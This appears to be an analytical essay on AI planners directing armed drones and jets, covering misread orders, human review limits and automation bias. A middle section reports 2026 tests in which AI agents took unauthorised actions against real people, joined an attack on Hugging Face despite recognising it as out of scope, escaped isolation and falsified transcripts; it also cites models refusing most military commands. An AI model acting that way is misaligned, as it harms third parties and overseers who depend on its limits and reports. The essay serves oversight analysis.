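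One engineer with a laptop controlled four small jet-powered drones as they took off, flew in formation and patrolled an area. When a simulated enemy approached, the software prompted the engineer to approve an interception, and the engineer agreed. After the enemy entered a no-fly zone, the software prompted the engineer again for approval to attack. The engineer ordered one drone to engage, and it fired a simulated missile.

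Mission planners did much of the work before take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* explains that they used Lattice, Anduril's command software, to set the patrol boundary, choose ready-made behaviours and require the drones to ask before attacking. The spoken codes then started these behaviours. The article describes software that converted speech to text and back, but doesn't mention a language model.

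If Wired's description is right, the language model relayed the engineer's spoken order to Lattice, which is degree 2. Lattice coordinated the drones, and other software flew them. A short list of fixed codes hardly needs a language model, since ordinary speech recognition could match each phrase to a command. A language model would be more useful if a pilot phrased an order in unexpected words, but it would also be more likely to misinterpret that order.

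The conditions were easy. Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) noted that there was no jamming and none of the general chaos of war, though it reported that the drones' routes were not planned in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine found it impossible to know how much Anduril had programmed beforehand. The drones also lacked a combat jet's advanced sensors, so Anduril simulated those too.

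### Where a planner could connect

A planner would most naturally connect through the channel that the F-22 pilot and the ground operators used. It would send a task such as "patrol this area" or "intercept that aircraft", and the jet's mission software would turn the task into manoeuvres. The times below are rough estimates.

| Decision | Time available | What makes it in recent tests | Is a language model fast enough? |
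|---|---|---|---|
| Where to patrol | Minutes | A pilot or operator | Yes |
| Whether to intercept a distant aircraft | Up to a few minutes | A pilot or operator | Usually |
| When to release a weapon | Seconds to minutes | A pilot or operator | Sometimes, but US policy for these jets reserves it for a person |
| How to turn in a dogfight or dodge a missile | Fractions of a second | An AI pilot | No |
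| How to keep the jet stable | Milliseconds | Flight control software | No |

In the middle rows, whether a planner is fast enough depends on distance. Two jets 80 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second will meet in a little over two minutes, which is long enough for dozens of exchanges with a language model. At three kilometres, they have five seconds. A planner could therefore start an intercept, but faster software would have to finish it. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* describes an AI of this faster type, which flew missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A.

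### A wrong order to a jet

The same wrong order does more damage when it goes to a jet than to a small attack drone. Suppose a commander wants a closer look at an unidentified aircraft, and the planner mislabels it as hostile. A small drone can reach only nearby targets, and its pilot may notice the mistake on camera. A jet's AIM-120 missile can hit aircraft up to 100 miles away, according to SlashGear. At that distance, the person who approves the shot can't see the target and has to rely on sensor data. If the planner's label appears on the same screen, that person may repeat the planner's mistake. The aircraft could be an airliner with hundreds of people on board, and recalling the jet would not stop a missile it had already launched.

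Losing the jet itself also matters more than losing a quadcopter. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, while the US Air Force plans to own 1,000 of these jets and requested $2.37 billion for the programme for 2027 alone. A planner that sent ten jets into an ambush would lose 1% of the planned fleet, whereas the same mistake with ten quadcopters would waste some cheap equipment.

A fighter pilot directing a few uncrewed jets doesn't face the backlog of approvals that hundreds of drones would create, although Anduril points out that pilots already have too many screens to watch and suggests voice commands for that reason. Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, because a jet that loses contact with its pilot must either break off or act alone. It doesn't justify a planner on the ground, which would lose contact with the jet too.

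## What happens when the machine misreads an order?

A planner can do harm without malfunctioning or rebelling if it tries to carry out an order but misunderstands what the commander wanted and sends armed aircraft to do something else. Justin Lynch of SCSP called this danger the "Thomas Becket problem". Tests in 2026 raised a second concern, because some AI systems recognised the limits of their task and went past them anyway.

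### The Thomas Becket problem

Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, had quarrelled for years with King Henry II over the powers of church and state. According to the traditional story, which Breaking Defense retold to explain Lynch's remark, the king exclaimed in 1170, "Who will rid me of this troublesome priest?" Some of his knights thought he wanted Becket dead and killed him in his cathedral. Breaking Defense added that AI can be more literal-minded than any person, and gave the hypothetical example of a badly worded request to "eliminate" or "remove" a problem.

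Henry II's words about Thomas Becket were literally a question, but the knights read an order into them. A planner can make the same mistake, or the opposite one of taking words too literally. If a commander asks for a report on every vehicle that crosses a bridge, an overly literal planner may not mention 40 soldiers who cross on foot. If the commander complains that the bridge is a nuisance, an overly eager planner may draw up an attack on it. Training a model to avoid one of these mistakes can make the other more likely.

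Human officers fill many of these gaps from shared training and from knowing their commander. Armies also use backbriefs, in which subordinates explain how they intend to carry out an order before they start. Henry's knights left without giving one. A planner at degree 2 does something similar when it submits its orders for approval. At degree 3, the drones may already be moving when the officer sees how the planner understood the request.

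The commander may also be part of the problem. In an April 2026 opinion piece for The Hill, *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake*, retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan applauded the size of the Pentagon's planned $54.6 billion investment in autonomous warfare but feared that the Pentagon would buy machines without preparing people to use them. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), they warned that military training was not yet producing leaders who could turn a commander's intent into instructions a machine can execute. They also pointed out that US forces had no joint framework for commanding large autonomous formations.

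Less than 2% of the money was for doctrine and integrating the new systems. Petraeus and Flanagan wanted Congress to reserve at least 5%, or about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design. They cited the Predator drone in Afghanistan and Iraq, where each continuous patrol needed nearly 150 people and the shortage of trained staff limited drone use more than the number of aircraft did. In October, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Petraeus had praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command but still wanted much faster preparation.

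Neither man opposes autonomous weapons, which makes the warning more persuasive. If officers can't yet state their intent precisely enough for a machine, a better model will still have to guess at what they left out.

### Four kinds of failure

People use "misreading" for several different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suppose a commander tells an AI planner to "clear the bridge by noon" so that a convoy can cross. Wrecked cars block the road, and a bus full of civilians has broken down among them. The commander wants a drone to look for mines and a recovery crew to tow the vehicles away.

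| Failure | What the planner does | What might prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous order | Takes "clear" to mean "destroy" and assigns attack drones to the vehicles | A question to the commander before launch |
| Invented fact | Adds an enemy gun that no sensor has detected and orders a strike on it | A rule that every target must match a sensor record |
| Goal pursued past its limits | Takes drones away from guarding a hospital, without permission, to meet the deadline | Permissions that the planner cannot change |
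| Unfamiliar situation | Mistakes nets that residents put up against drones for military camouflage | A pause whenever the scene differs too much from the training data |

Asking the commander would solve the first problem only if the planner recognised that "clear" has more than one meaning. Models may tend to proceed without asking. Tyler Saltsman, founder of the military AI company Edgerunner AI, argued in Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) that popular language models tend to flatter and reassure even when the user is wrong. He sells a competing product, so his view needs independent support, but a planner with that tendency would be bad at judging when to ask a commander for clarification.

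Invented facts are easier to check, at least when a reliable record exists. Conventional software could compare the supposed gun with the list of objects the sensors have found. This check would not catch outdated records, such as the coordinates of the school in Minab.

A planner that takes drones from the hospital may have understood the order perfectly. In that case, better language skills would not help, and a more capable model might find more ways around its limits. The remedy has to be software outside the model that decides which drones the planner may command.

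Unfamiliar situations are the hardest to prepare for, because nobody can list them in advance. War produces them constantly as each side changes its equipment and methods. The pause listed in the table depends on the software detecting that something is unfamiliar, but a recognition model can give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data. An enemy can also try to cause any of the four failures by manipulating the information that reaches the planner.

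### AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

The best recent evidence of AI systems pursuing goals past their limits comes from computer security. Developers test AI agents (language models that use software tools to work through many steps) by asking them to break into simulated networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one such exercise 122 times in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

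In the same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which quoted reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

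Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in the AISI result, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the behaviour came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the 19 actions are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI also identified causes in its own test. It had given the agents open access to the internet, had switched off some of the developers' safety filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions to solve it properly.

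Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In three incidents, a misconfigured test environment let a Claude model reach the internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 first concluded that its actions would be a real attack, but then went back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped by itself, although Anthropic thought it had still gone too far.

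The rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, is not a useful estimate of how often a model would exceed its limits, because most runs presumably never gave the model an open route to the internet.

### What carries over to weapons

AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 is not a reliable estimate for a drone swarm, because the agents were solving hacking problems, which reward finding routes that a system's designer overlooked. They also had general-purpose computers and the open internet. A planner that can only choose from a fixed list of drone commands has far fewer ways to go beyond its task. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

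In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given, by accident, a task with no legitimate solution. Commanders also often set tasks that turn out to be impossible within the limits they have given. A planner might be told to destroy a launcher by noon when it has already left the area, or to clear a bridge with too few drones. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. An agent trained mainly to succeed may instead broaden what it counts as a launcher or take drones it has no permission to use.

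Agents can also choose the wrong people as targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in the information it had found. A planner that combines fragments of intelligence would use different evidence, but it could also mistake a coincidence for a connection and plan the rest of the mission around it.

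The confusion between tests and reality may matter more for armed forces than for software companies. Military staff rehearse with the same maps, message formats and command systems that they use in war. A planner that mistook a real operation for an exercise might accept a risk to civilians because it treated them as simulated. This is only a possibility so far, and AISI is still unsure when its agent recognised that its actions were real.

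### Ability and reliability

An agent that can break into a company's network can still be too unreliable for a military task. METR measures AI ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

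If a model has an even chance of completing an eight-hour task and the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power of *t*/8. It would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about two and a half hours, but a 99% chance only if the task took about seven minutes. These are not METR's figures, and real models don't fail at a constant rate. But a military buyer who hears that a model can do a full day's work should ask how often it succeeds, because a 50% success rate is too low for carrying out an order to attack.

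Small error rates also add up over a mission, as they would over the 13 steps of the Air Force's battle management. For example, if each of fifty orders has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, all fifty will be right only about 60% of the time.

Whether the errors are independent matters greatly. The next illustration compares fifty human operators, who each independently misread 1% of orders, with fifty drones controlled by a single model. The model misreads 1% of missions, and when it does, it gives all fifty drones the wrong order.

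| Result | Fifty independent operators, in 100 missions | Fifty drones under one model, in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong orders | About 60 | 99 |
| One wrong order | About 31 | 0 |
| Two wrong orders | About 8 | 0 |
| Three to 49 wrong orders | About 1 | 0 |
| All fifty orders wrong | Practically never | 1 |

Over 100 missions of 50 orders each, fifty independent operators and a single shared model both make 50 mistakes on average. The shared model gets 99 missions entirely right, compared with about 60 for the operators, but it misreads all 50 orders in the remaining mission. The chance that all fifty operators fail in the same mission is 1 in 10^100, so it would never happen in practice.

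A commander might accept that trade-off for an unarmed search, because if the whole search fails once in a hundred times, the drones can fly it again. One armed drone acting on a wrong order can kill people, but fifty doing so at once could destroy a refugee convoy or attack an ally before anyone worked out what was wrong. One operator's mistake is also easier to contain, because the other 49 operators are doing the right thing and one of them may notice the drone that is behaving differently.

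Real forces lie somewhere between the two columns. Human errors are not fully independent, because a wrong map or a bad briefing can mislead a whole unit. Drones under one model don't always fail together either, since each may report something different from its position. But a shared model can repeat the same mistake, like the one that accepted Ramos Silva and Burke's fake emergency order every time.

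Errors can also spread from one agent to another, as METR's investigation shows. OpenAI's agents ran separately, and only some of them joined the attack. Those that did had been sharing ideas and assigning one another work, so hundreds of agents could end up following one agent's bad plan. Using several different models in a swarm would reduce the risk of a common fault, but not if the models could persuade one another.

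### Fixed limits and recall commands

Supporters of a direct connection can reply that a planner does not have to be perfect. Engineers can set fixed limits on what it does, commanders can extend its duties in stages as it passes tests, and an officer can keep the ability to recall the drones.

Fixed limits work best against a planner that pursues its goal too far. Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server has a mode in which no model can change the plan during the flight. The autopilot follows the stored route, the server carries out a few fixed safety actions, and the model only monitors. A planner restricted in this way could not take drones from the hospital halfway through the mission, but it also could not react to new information about the weather or other aircraft, so it would lose much of the replanning that makes degree 3 attractive.

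Some so-called guardrails are much weaker. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, they are short pieces of text that software adds to the model's instructions during a mission. The developers wrote them after the same failures kept occurring in early runs. They made the system more robust, but they cover only failures that have already occurred. Because they are instructions, the model can also misread them like any other order, a weakness that a boundary in conventional software does not have.

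The AISI incident supports this distinction. No agent tried to break out of the closed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. The agents caused trouble through their internet access, which AISI had left open because it believed they would use it only for their task. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. OpenAI, however, had intended to isolate its agents but left a gap that they found. External limits are much safer than instructions, but only where the designers have anticipated the route the agent takes.

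Boundaries on the planner's actions don't settle what "clear the bridge" means. If the planner has permission to attack vehicles on the bridge, a validator will pass the order to destroy the bus, just as it passed the swapped search areas in the mountain-rescue example. The commander could prevent this by forbidding all attacks in that mission. Narrow permissions like this are probably the best protection against ambiguity, but the commander must foresee which misunderstandings would be dangerous.

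A recall command helps if someone notices the mistake in time and the radio link works. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. With a similar delay, an attack drone with a 20-minute flight would finish it before anyone noticed the mistake. The recall signal should also reach the drones without passing through the planner, which could misread that order too.

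Corrections to an AI agent can also fail unnoticed. In a March 2026 paper quoted by Defense One, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas an AI agent can. He says an agent can also absorb a correction or resist an operator's assessment in ways that current procedures cannot detect. A waypoint-following drone can still receive the wrong waypoints, but anyone can check its stored route against the order. An agent has no stored route that shows how it will interpret the next report it receives.

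### The testing problem

Staged testing is the most promising part of the reply because it could show which tasks a planner handles well. A force might start in simulation, move to unarmed drones, and allow weapons only on a closed range. It could also have the planner write orders during exercises without sending them, then compare them with the staff's orders. Such trials would be cheap enough to repeat thousands of times and would expose many ambiguous phrases.

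Testing whether a model misreads orders would take many trials. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 successes in a row, as in Scout AI's case, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Adding drones to each mission does not reduce the number of missions needed if all the drones share a model and an order. Six test missions with fifty drones each would then produce 300 drone flights but only six chances to see the model misread an order.

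The tests also have to resemble wartime conditions. Jacobs connects Michael Horowitz's doubts about verifying models like Scout AI's with the failures of civilian models at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping. Engineers can test a conventional validator by trying values on either side of each limit, but they have no similar way to cover every combination of what a tired commander might say and what the drones might encounter.

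Test records may be less trustworthy than they look. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. A military evaluator should therefore rely on records that the planner cannot edit, such as each drone's position data, although these don't always show why the planner sent a drone where it did.

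A good test result may not stay valid for long. If a supplier updates the model, or the Pentagon replaces it, as it decided to do with Claude, the new model may misread different orders, and much of the testing has to be repeated. This favours small, stable models for weapons over the newest commercial model, even if the newest one scores better on average.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether the military has done this work. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, criticises the Pentagon for often hiding from Congress and the public even basic information about the safety and effectiveness of its AI systems. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a published list of failures. But supporters who cite staged testing as a safeguard need someone independent to see the results, including the missions that went wrong.

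### Human soldiers misread orders too

Humans misread orders too, as Becket's killers did, and armies have done so throughout their history. At Balaclava in 1854, a British cavalry brigade charged the wrong Russian guns after receiving a vague written order. An AI planner that misread fewer orders than a human staff could save lives even if some of its mistakes looked absurd, so occasional failure would be a poor reason to reject it.

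But the comparison also has to cover whether someone can catch a mistake before the attack. Soldiers who receive an order to clear a bridge can see the bus and ask what the commander wants. At degree 4, nobody has to look at the bus before the attack. The public evidence also does not compare how often people and AI planners misunderstand the same orders, since DASH-3 compared the quality of their draft plans.

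Models sometimes refuse orders, but a refusal does not necessarily show good judgement. A paper that Saltsman co-wrote found that well-known models rejected military commands about 98% of the time. If that is typical, those models are useless for many military tasks, and developers will have to make them more compliant. It will be hard to do this without losing the refusals a commander would want, such as a refusal to attack the bus.

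Saltsman's answer is to build smaller models for military use. Edgerunner trains its own on selected military data, with help from former operators, and the models can run without an internet connection. The company's new agent, WarClaw, mostly searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts documents, so its use so far provides little evidence about commanding drones. Edgerunner's agents are also supposed to get their operator's permission before choosing a strategy. In a system that controlled weapons, the same rule would be a form of degree 2, and the operator would have to catch anything the planner had misread.

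## Can a human check keep up?

An officer who has to approve a planner's orders can catch a misreading only with enough time and information to look for it. SCSP's analysts expected the time to be manageable because, they told Breaking Defense, checking a draft plan is much quicker than writing one.

A reviewer can quickly catch mistakes that are visible in the plan itself. An officer who knows the area will notice within seconds that a plan sends tanks over a footbridge. But a reviewer could have caught a mistake like the outdated coordinates in Minab only with a recent image. Staff writing the plan from scratch would have needed that image too, so the AI planner saves the work of writing the plan but not of checking the coordinates.

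SCSP's claim also assumes that drafts arrive no faster than someone can read them. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, an AI tool wrote ten options. An officer who spent a minute on each would finish in ten minutes, sooner than human staff could write three. At the same pace, an hour's output from one company's tool, more than 6,000 solutions, would take over 100 hours to read. In practice, software would rank the solutions and the officer would read the top few, so the software's ranking would determine which ones a person sees.

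### A pilot for every drone, or a hundred drones for one supervisor

Armies want to reduce the human role mainly because drones need so many people. CSIS counts three to six people for each small attack drone, so flying a hundred at once would require 300 to 600.

The real number could be lower, because only the pilot has to stay with a single drone. Krishnan and Ting report that small units usually keep a dedicated operator for each drone in sustained operations, because flying and watching several at once is too much work. But if the engineer, the person watching the sensor feeds and the commander could each serve five drones, a hundred drones would need 100 pilots and 60 other people.

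Manufacturers promise to remove this limit. Malloy Aeronautics' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) argues that deciding drone by drone does not scale and proposes that one operator set the objective for a whole swarm. It reports demonstrations with several air and ground vehicles but gives no figures on the operator's workload or mistakes.

If one supervisor oversees a hundred drones and each sends an approval request every ten minutes, the supervisor receives ten requests a minute, which leaves six seconds for each. Requests would also bunch together. If they arrived at random and the supervisor needed exactly five seconds for each, a request would wait about 12 seconds on average before the supervisor looked at it.

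The next table shows how the numbers change if each review takes longer, with requests still arriving at the same rate and supervisors never taking a break.

| Time for each review | Drones per supervisor | Supervisors for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 100 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 20 |

An army that automated the flying but gave every request two minutes of human attention would need twenty supervisors, still far fewer than 160 crew members, let alone 600. It would therefore keep most of the savings in staff. Reviews would be limited to six seconds only if the army chose to use a single supervisor.

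The army could also require approval only for strikes. Most requests might concern routine moves, such as searching a new area or returning for a fresh battery. If only one request in 20 were for a strike, a hundred drones would generate five strike requests every ten minutes, and a single supervisor could spend two minutes on each. Limiting approval to strikes would not help in a large coordinated attack, when dozens of strike requests might arrive within the same minute.

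### The OFFSET swarm trials

The best evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms in mock towns on army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of one team's swarm commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarms had up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles, and sometimes up to 100 simulated vehicles.

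The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. For most tasks, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Each vehicle then worked out its own route. The commander could also launch a plan that the team had prepared and tested in a simulator.

Over 12 shifts, sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a hundred robots of different kinds.

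Their evidence supports that conclusion only for people who know the system extremely well, because the only two commanders who took part had both helped develop it. The algorithm also could not measure visual workload, a major part of the job, directly because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers instead used a model of someone supervising a single large drone.

Printed tags also stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, so the drones' software only had to look up each tag in a list rather than tell a soldier from a farmer. Adams and colleagues thought that errors in recognising real objects could add to the workload, and they expected even a few live video feeds to increase it. Someone approving a real strike would need live video most, but the team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the drones often lost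 contact.

The job was hardest when the commander had to deal with individual vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose them. During one shift, this commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a mixed group, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Another time, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. A low workload score would not reveal that problem, because a person can comfortably give orders based on a wrong map.

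A swarm with one commander can still need several people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. The commander followed the situation but did not direct the swarm, and an operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A "health engineer" monitored the network and the individual robots, while a field operations officer and support staff looked after the machines on the ground.

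*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people keep track of drones when the number changes. Thirty-four online volunteers watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight at once reduced it. Some volunteers said they felt panicked.

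Hunt and colleagues noted that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The volunteers also didn't have to approve anything. Still, the result suggests that averages can mislead. A supervisor who copes with 12 drones for an hour may do worse when another eight suddenly arrive, which could easily happen at the start of an attack.

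### Who follows a machine's advice

Even with enough time, a reviewer may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, such as by approving a strike on the wrong vehicle, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Degree 2 is mainly exposed to errors of commission, since someone must approve each order. Degree 3 is more exposed to errors of omission, because a wrong task goes ahead if the supervisor notices nothing.

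*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice in a military task, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

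People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had got every practice round wrong followed the AI more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right.

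However, many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct out of five in practice questions, little better than tossing a coin. They were also members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often a trained officer would approve a bad strike.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test in May 2025. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This suggests that training can help, but the researchers could not prove that training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the test, and none had to do it during a long shift or under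 fire.

Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every third plan has a reason to keep looking, but after 99 correct plans in a row, the reviewer may come to see checking as a waste of time.

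### Approval as a habit

People who use AI agents for office work and programming already face a stream of approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. The researchers warned that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue, so it does not show growing trust. A military that used an officer's past approvals as evidence for removing the check could therefore mistake habit or fatigue for trust.

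*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. Human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command but did not explain what it would do to the files. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it does not measure how often reviews succeed. Its findings do suggest that a request for a strike should give the officer a recent picture and a list of nearby buildings to judge, since a target number and a set of coordinates are about as informative as a line of code.

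One possible remedy is to replace repeated requests with rules that a person sets in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

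Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked fewer unwanted actions. Its success rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them later. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

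The figures imply that about 60% of the unwanted actions got through in the group with rules, and about 40% in the group that approved every action. The tasks were civilian and the stakes imaginary, so these rates can't predict what would happen with armed drones. But they weaken the case for two simple answers to approval fatigue. People who checked each action still let many unwanted ones through, and setting rules helped only if people were willing to commit to a firm one.

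An opponent could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, consider approval fatigue a central weakness of checking each action. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. In a war, an opponent could use cheap decoys to trigger strike requests from every drone in an area. The officer would then have to reject dozens of false targets, perhaps just before a real mistake appeared.

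### The Patriot losses and the Gaza reports

The best-known military example of over-reliance on automation comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents and killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the system's automated tracking and in its software for telling friend from foe contributed to both. They write that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this chain of human and machine failures more likely. The crews therefore did not provide an independent check. A crew that routinely goes along with the machine needs a strong reason to stop, and may have very little time to find one.

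Removing the machine's influence would not solve the problem either, because people also tend to reject good advice from software, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A human check can therefore lead to disaster even when the software is right, although this is a reason to improve such checks more than to remove them.

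The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. Early press reports claimed Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system that searched records for suspected fighters. The Israeli military denied that software decided whom to attack and said analysts examined each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the reports were probably wrong about how short the reviews were. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

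The length of the reviews matters greatly for judging what happened, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts how long they took. If Kahn and her co-authors are right, though, the most important human decision came before any officer looked at a name. Suppose commanders accept suggestions that are right 90% of the time. About 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be there by mistake. A careful officer might catch some of these errors, but only with information the software had not already used.

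### Three places for the human decision

An army can require a human decision at different points, and the person has different information at each one. In the next table, the figures for approving each attack come from the earlier example of a hundred drones.

| Human decision | What the person can know | Errors that get through | How many drones it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole plan | The aim, the map and the intelligence available before launch | Faults hidden in a long plan, and anything that changes after launch | Hundreds, if the plan puts them into a few groups |
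| Approve each attack | What the drone's sensors show just before the strike | Misleading pictures, wrong labels and approvals out of habit | About 100 per supervisor if strikes are rare and spread out, far fewer in a mass attack |
| Set limits of area, time and target type, with a power to stop | The kind of target and place, but not each object the drones will find | Any wrong target that fits the limits, unless someone stops the attack in time | No fixed number, but a timely stop becomes less likely as numbers grow |

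Suppose the drones in the earlier example, searching for a missile launcher in a wood, a quarry or a village, are armed. Before take-off, the commander has time to study the plan, ask the intelligence staff about the village and remove it from the list of places where the drones may attack. The number of drones hardly matters at this stage, because a plan for 30 drones in three groups is not much harder to read than a plan for three drones. But the commander can't know that a crane has arrived in the quarry since the last photograph.

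An officer who approves each attack might see the crane on camera. Of the three checks, this is the only one in which a person looks at the actual object just before the strike. But a blurred picture with the label "launcher, 92%" may lead the officer to see a launcher, particularly if the last 50 labels were correct. This check also depends most on a working video link. If the enemy jams the link, the drones must either give up the attack or carry it out without approval.

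Limits set in advance work without a communications link. The commander could allow attacks only inside the quarry, only for the next 20 minutes and only on missile launchers. Conventional software can easily enforce the first two limits. The third depends on recognition software, so the limits would allow an attack on a crane in the quarry if the software mistook it for a launcher. Choosing a quarry with no civilians in it protects people better than describing the target precisely, because software can measure position much more reliably than it can identify a vehicle.

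One person supervising many drones may not be able to stop an attack in time. If a supervisor looks at each of a hundred drones for two seconds, a full round takes 200 seconds. A drone that begins an attack just after the supervisor has looked at it, 15 seconds from its target, will strike about three minutes before the supervisor looks at it again. An automatic alert for every attack would help, but the supervisor would have only 15 seconds to look, decide and send the order to stop. Designers could make the drone wait for a minute after the alert, but in a fast-moving fight a target such as a mobile launcher might escape in that time.

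Armies can combine the three. A commander could approve the plan, let the planner move the drones within a fixed area, and require separate approval for each strike. The officer would not have to approve hundreds of harmless turns and would have more attention left for the few decisions that could kill someone. The Singapore report lists similar ideas for civilian agents, including a review of the plan before it starts and a special warning before any irreversible action. A strike would clearly warrant such a warning.

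### When approval is only a formality

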